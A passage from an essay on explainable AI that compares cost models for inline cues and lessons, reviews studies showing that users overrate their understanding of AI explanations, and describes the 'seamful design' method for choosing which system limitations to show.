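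They disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation has to let people check the answer. A general statement about when a system is unreliable can't prove any one answer wrong, but it can prompt people to use what they know. For example, a warning that the chatbot often invents deadlines when there is no lease doesn't reveal the right deadline, but the tenant may remember agreeing one with the landlord. The objection seems right, and it matters for any explanation meant to build a mental model, because such explanations rarely settle a single case.

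The method works only when there is a correct answer and a way to score mistakes, which are easier to find for a deadline than for whether a chatbot is empathetic. A designer who is unsure how bad each mistake is can calculate the worst result over many possible scores. The designer also needs enough past cases with known outcomes, and has to group similar texts or images together, because otherwise each case would be unique and the calculation would treat it as if it revealed the outcome.

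The most important limit of *u*(*a*, *s*) is that it leaves out reading time. Someone who reaches the right answer after an hour gets the same score as someone who reaches it in five seconds. A designer can fix this by subtracting the reading time. If the margin note saves 18 seconds per letter and takes five to read, the net gain is 13 seconds. For a lesson, the designer also has to count all the later decisions it might improve.

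### A worked example

The following figures are also invented. A system's outputs are still wrong 10% of the time, and a missed error still wastes ten minutes. One user spends five seconds per output reading an inline cue, like the margin note, and catches half the errors. Another takes a 30-minute lesson on where the system fails, then spends two seconds checking each output and catches 70% of the errors. For simplicity, correcting a caught error takes no time.

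cost per output = checking time + (error rate × share of errors missed × cost of a missed error)

| | Inline cue | Lesson, then quick checks |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per output | 0.083 minutes | 0.033 minutes |
| Missed errors, cost per output | 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 minutes | 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.3 minutes |
| Total per output | 0.583 minutes | 0.333 minutes |

The lesson saves a quarter of a minute per output, so it pays for itself after

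30 ÷ (0.583 − 0.333) = 120 outputs

A clinician who sees 30 patients a day would make up the time spent learning how the system works in four days, while a tenant who writes two letters a month would need five years.

The result also depends on how much time a missed error wastes. The user recovers the time spent on the lesson after 24 outputs if a missed error wastes an hour, but only after about 430 if it wastes a minute.

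Suppose the developer updates the system every 100 outputs, and each update changes the errors so much that the lesson becomes useless. The lesson takes 30 minutes but saves only 25 before the next update, so the user never recovers the time spent on it. A compatible update would avoid some of this loss, and so would a good change notice. If the user could read a notice in two minutes and again catch 70% of the errors, they would recover the time spent on the original lesson and the notice by output 128. After that, they would save a net 23 minutes between updates.

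The lesson can also fail by making the user trust the system too much. If the user then catches only 40% of the errors, the time per output rises to 0.633 minutes, which is more than with the cue, even before counting the 30 minutes for the lesson. With these figures, the lesson can save time only if the user catches more than 45% of the errors.

Designers therefore need the catch rate more than any other number, but it is also the hardest to guess. In the cover-letter experiment, for instance, the lesson appeared to do the opposite of what the researchers expected.

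### Why users' ratings can't settle it

Users may not know which explanation they understood best, though asking them would be easier. In an experiment reported in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), people played private lenders and looked at a table of 16 loan requests. An AI had estimated each borrower's risk of missing a payment. Red cells had raised the estimate and blue ones had lowered it, and hovering over a cell showed by how much.

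These are local explanations, meaning that each one covers a single prediction. Participants had to work out the general pattern for themselves. Forty did so on a video call with a researcher, and 107 worked alone online. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Stage | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
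| After writing down how the AI behaved | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on predicting the AI's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the eight-question test, people on the video calls averaged 2.85 correct answers and people online averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. They had learned something, but much less than they thought. Writing an explanation of the AI was enough to lower the ratings on the video calls, where people spent longer on the explanation. Online, ratings hardly moved until people saw their results.

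Chromik and colleagues call this an illusion of explanatory depth, which He and colleagues also suspected in their study of loan predictions. The experiment doesn't show how much of the illusion came from the explanations, because nobody took the test without them and a poor result would probably lower anyone's confidence. But the online ratings rose after people saw the explanations, so a designer who relied on those ratings alone would have judged the explanations a success.

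People can even be impressed by an explanation that they know they don't understand. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which three robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers. People with a background in AI found it the least understandable of the three, yet rated it as more intelligent because the numbers suggested mathematics. Some people without that background thought the robot was intelligent because they couldn't follow the numbers.

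People who rated their own understanding higher overall also tended to score higher on the test. The correlation was 0.44 among users of PatchLens, the tool for changing a language model's activations, and 0.52 among users of the other tool in that study. But Lincroft and colleagues could not establish whether people knew which of the nine topics they had understood, and 15 of the 61 participants gave the same rating for all nine. The two groups also rated themselves about equally, despite the gap in their test scores. Ratings may help identify a person who needs more help, but they are a poor way to choose between two tools.

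### Brief explanations with more on request

A designer can combine a cue with a lesson by showing something brief and letting people ask for more. Chromik's loan table uses colours that people can read at a glance and shows exact numbers on hover. PatchLens shows hints only when a learner asks for them. The first hint points to what to look at, the next names particular rows and columns, and the last loads a working experiment. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik cites evidence that visual cues are easier to understand when written reasons are added.

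People have used all three of these features, but the studies of the loan table and PatchLens tested each design as a whole, so they can't show whether layering the information helped. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because hardly anyone opened the home heating controller's detailed charts. Penda's clinic tool has the best evidence of any layered design, but that evidence shows only that clinicians made fewer errors, not that patients were healthier.

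Another way is to explain more when the system is likely to be wrong. In the example above, suppose the software flags 20 of every 100 outputs, and these include eight of the ten errors. The user spends 30 seconds on each flagged output and catches 90% of the errors among them. Checking takes ten minutes and the 2.8 missed errors add 28 minutes, for a total of 38. Checking all 100 outputs this way would take 50 minutes and miss one error, for a total of 60 minutes. The five-second cue on every output takes about 58 minutes in total.

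The flags save time only if they are accurate, and people may come to trust everything that isn't flagged. The evidence so far is mixed. In the speech translation study, highlighting likely errors improved people's answers but also led them to request new translations too often. In the product-review experiment, an explanation that gave reasons for one answer in some cases and for both answers in others raised accuracy by about one point for book reviews and lowered it by about one point for beer reviews.

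A third approach is to help people test a doubtful answer. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) suggest breaking a question to a chatbot into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. The tenant might ask for the address of the flat and the date the lease began. If the chatbot gets those wrong, the tenant has a reason to doubt the deadline. In an experiment the paper cites, such questions made people better at judging whether to trust an answer.

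Two papers propose other combinations but did not test them. *Sensible AI* suggests that every member of a medical team should review a predicted diagnosis alone before they discuss it, and that the software should ask for a reason when doctors reject one. Ehsan and Riedl's 2021 paper suggests prompting users with what-if questions to make them think before they accept an explanation. All of these suggestions would take up more of the user's time.

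### Choosing which seams to show

Seamful design needs a way to choose which of a system's limits to reveal, and *Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) presents one. Its example is a loan officer called Nadia, whose software rejects one of the bank's best customers. The software lists the facts behind the rejection, and none looks wrong. But the software dates from 2020, when applicants could have at most three active loans. The limit rose to five in 2021, and this customer has four. If Nadia knew about the change, she could ask for a manual review.

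The mismatch between the old limit and the new one is a seam. Even a perfect reasoner would learn something new from the note, because the software couldn't have computed the new limit from the customer's file and its own prediction. Guo and colleagues' proof that a perfect reasoner gains nothing from an explanation therefore doesn't apply here.

The method for finding seams has three steps, which the tenant's chatbot can illustrate:

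1. **Imagine a breakdown.** The designers ask what could go wrong. For example, the tenant sends a letter with an invented deadline.
2. **Work out how to cause it.** They pretend that they want this to happen, and look for ways to bring it about at each stage from collecting data to updating the system. They write down each seam as an expectation and a reality: "We expected people to attach a lease. Many don't."
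3. **Decide what to show.** A seam earns a place on the screen if it helps the user act on an output, gives them grounds to reject it, or lets them adapt it. "No lease attached, so this deadline has no source" would qualify.

Ideally, a bank that knows its software is out of date would fix it. Ehsan and colleagues say that finding seams gives developers a list of things to fix, but they argue that some fixes have to wait, for instance when regulators change a rule faster than the developer can update the model. The note is an easy stopgap until the model is updated.

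The researchers tried the method with 43 people in sessions that lasted 65 minutes on average. Participants worked on Nadia's case, using sample breakdowns and seams that the researchers had prepared with loan officers. The participants produced 85 seams and chose to reveal 47. Of those, 35 came from the stages after a system is put into use, such as updates or the way people use its outputs. Only one participant knew about seamful design beforehand, but all found at least one seam.

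In the later paper, Ehsan and Riedl describe the 43 participants as "real-world AI users", which is misleading because only five were loan officers, the people who would use such software. The rest were mostly researchers, data scientists, designers and product managers. The study is therefore evidence that people who build AI systems can learn the method quickly.

The study is much weaker evidence that the method helps users. Participants thought seams would help people decide when to trust an AI, but the researchers had told them at the start why seams might be useful. The study did not compare loan decisions made with and without the notes. The researchers describe their findings as formative and leave the effect on users to future work.

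Some participants also worried that a product team and an ethics team might disagree about which seams to reveal. One participant wanted to know how many decisions each seam affected, so that a seam affecting 35% of decisions would take priority over one affecting 10%. This is close to asking how valuable each explanation would be, though a rare seam could still matter more if the mistakes it causes are serious.

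Showing a seam only when it matters could take less of the user's time. Nadia doesn't need to read about the loan limit in every file, only when an applicant has four or five active loans. A trial could give loan officers the same applications with no note about the limit, with the note on every rejection, and with the note only where it applies. It should include some applicants with four loans whom the bank ought to reject for other reasons, to test whether the note leads officers to approve them too.
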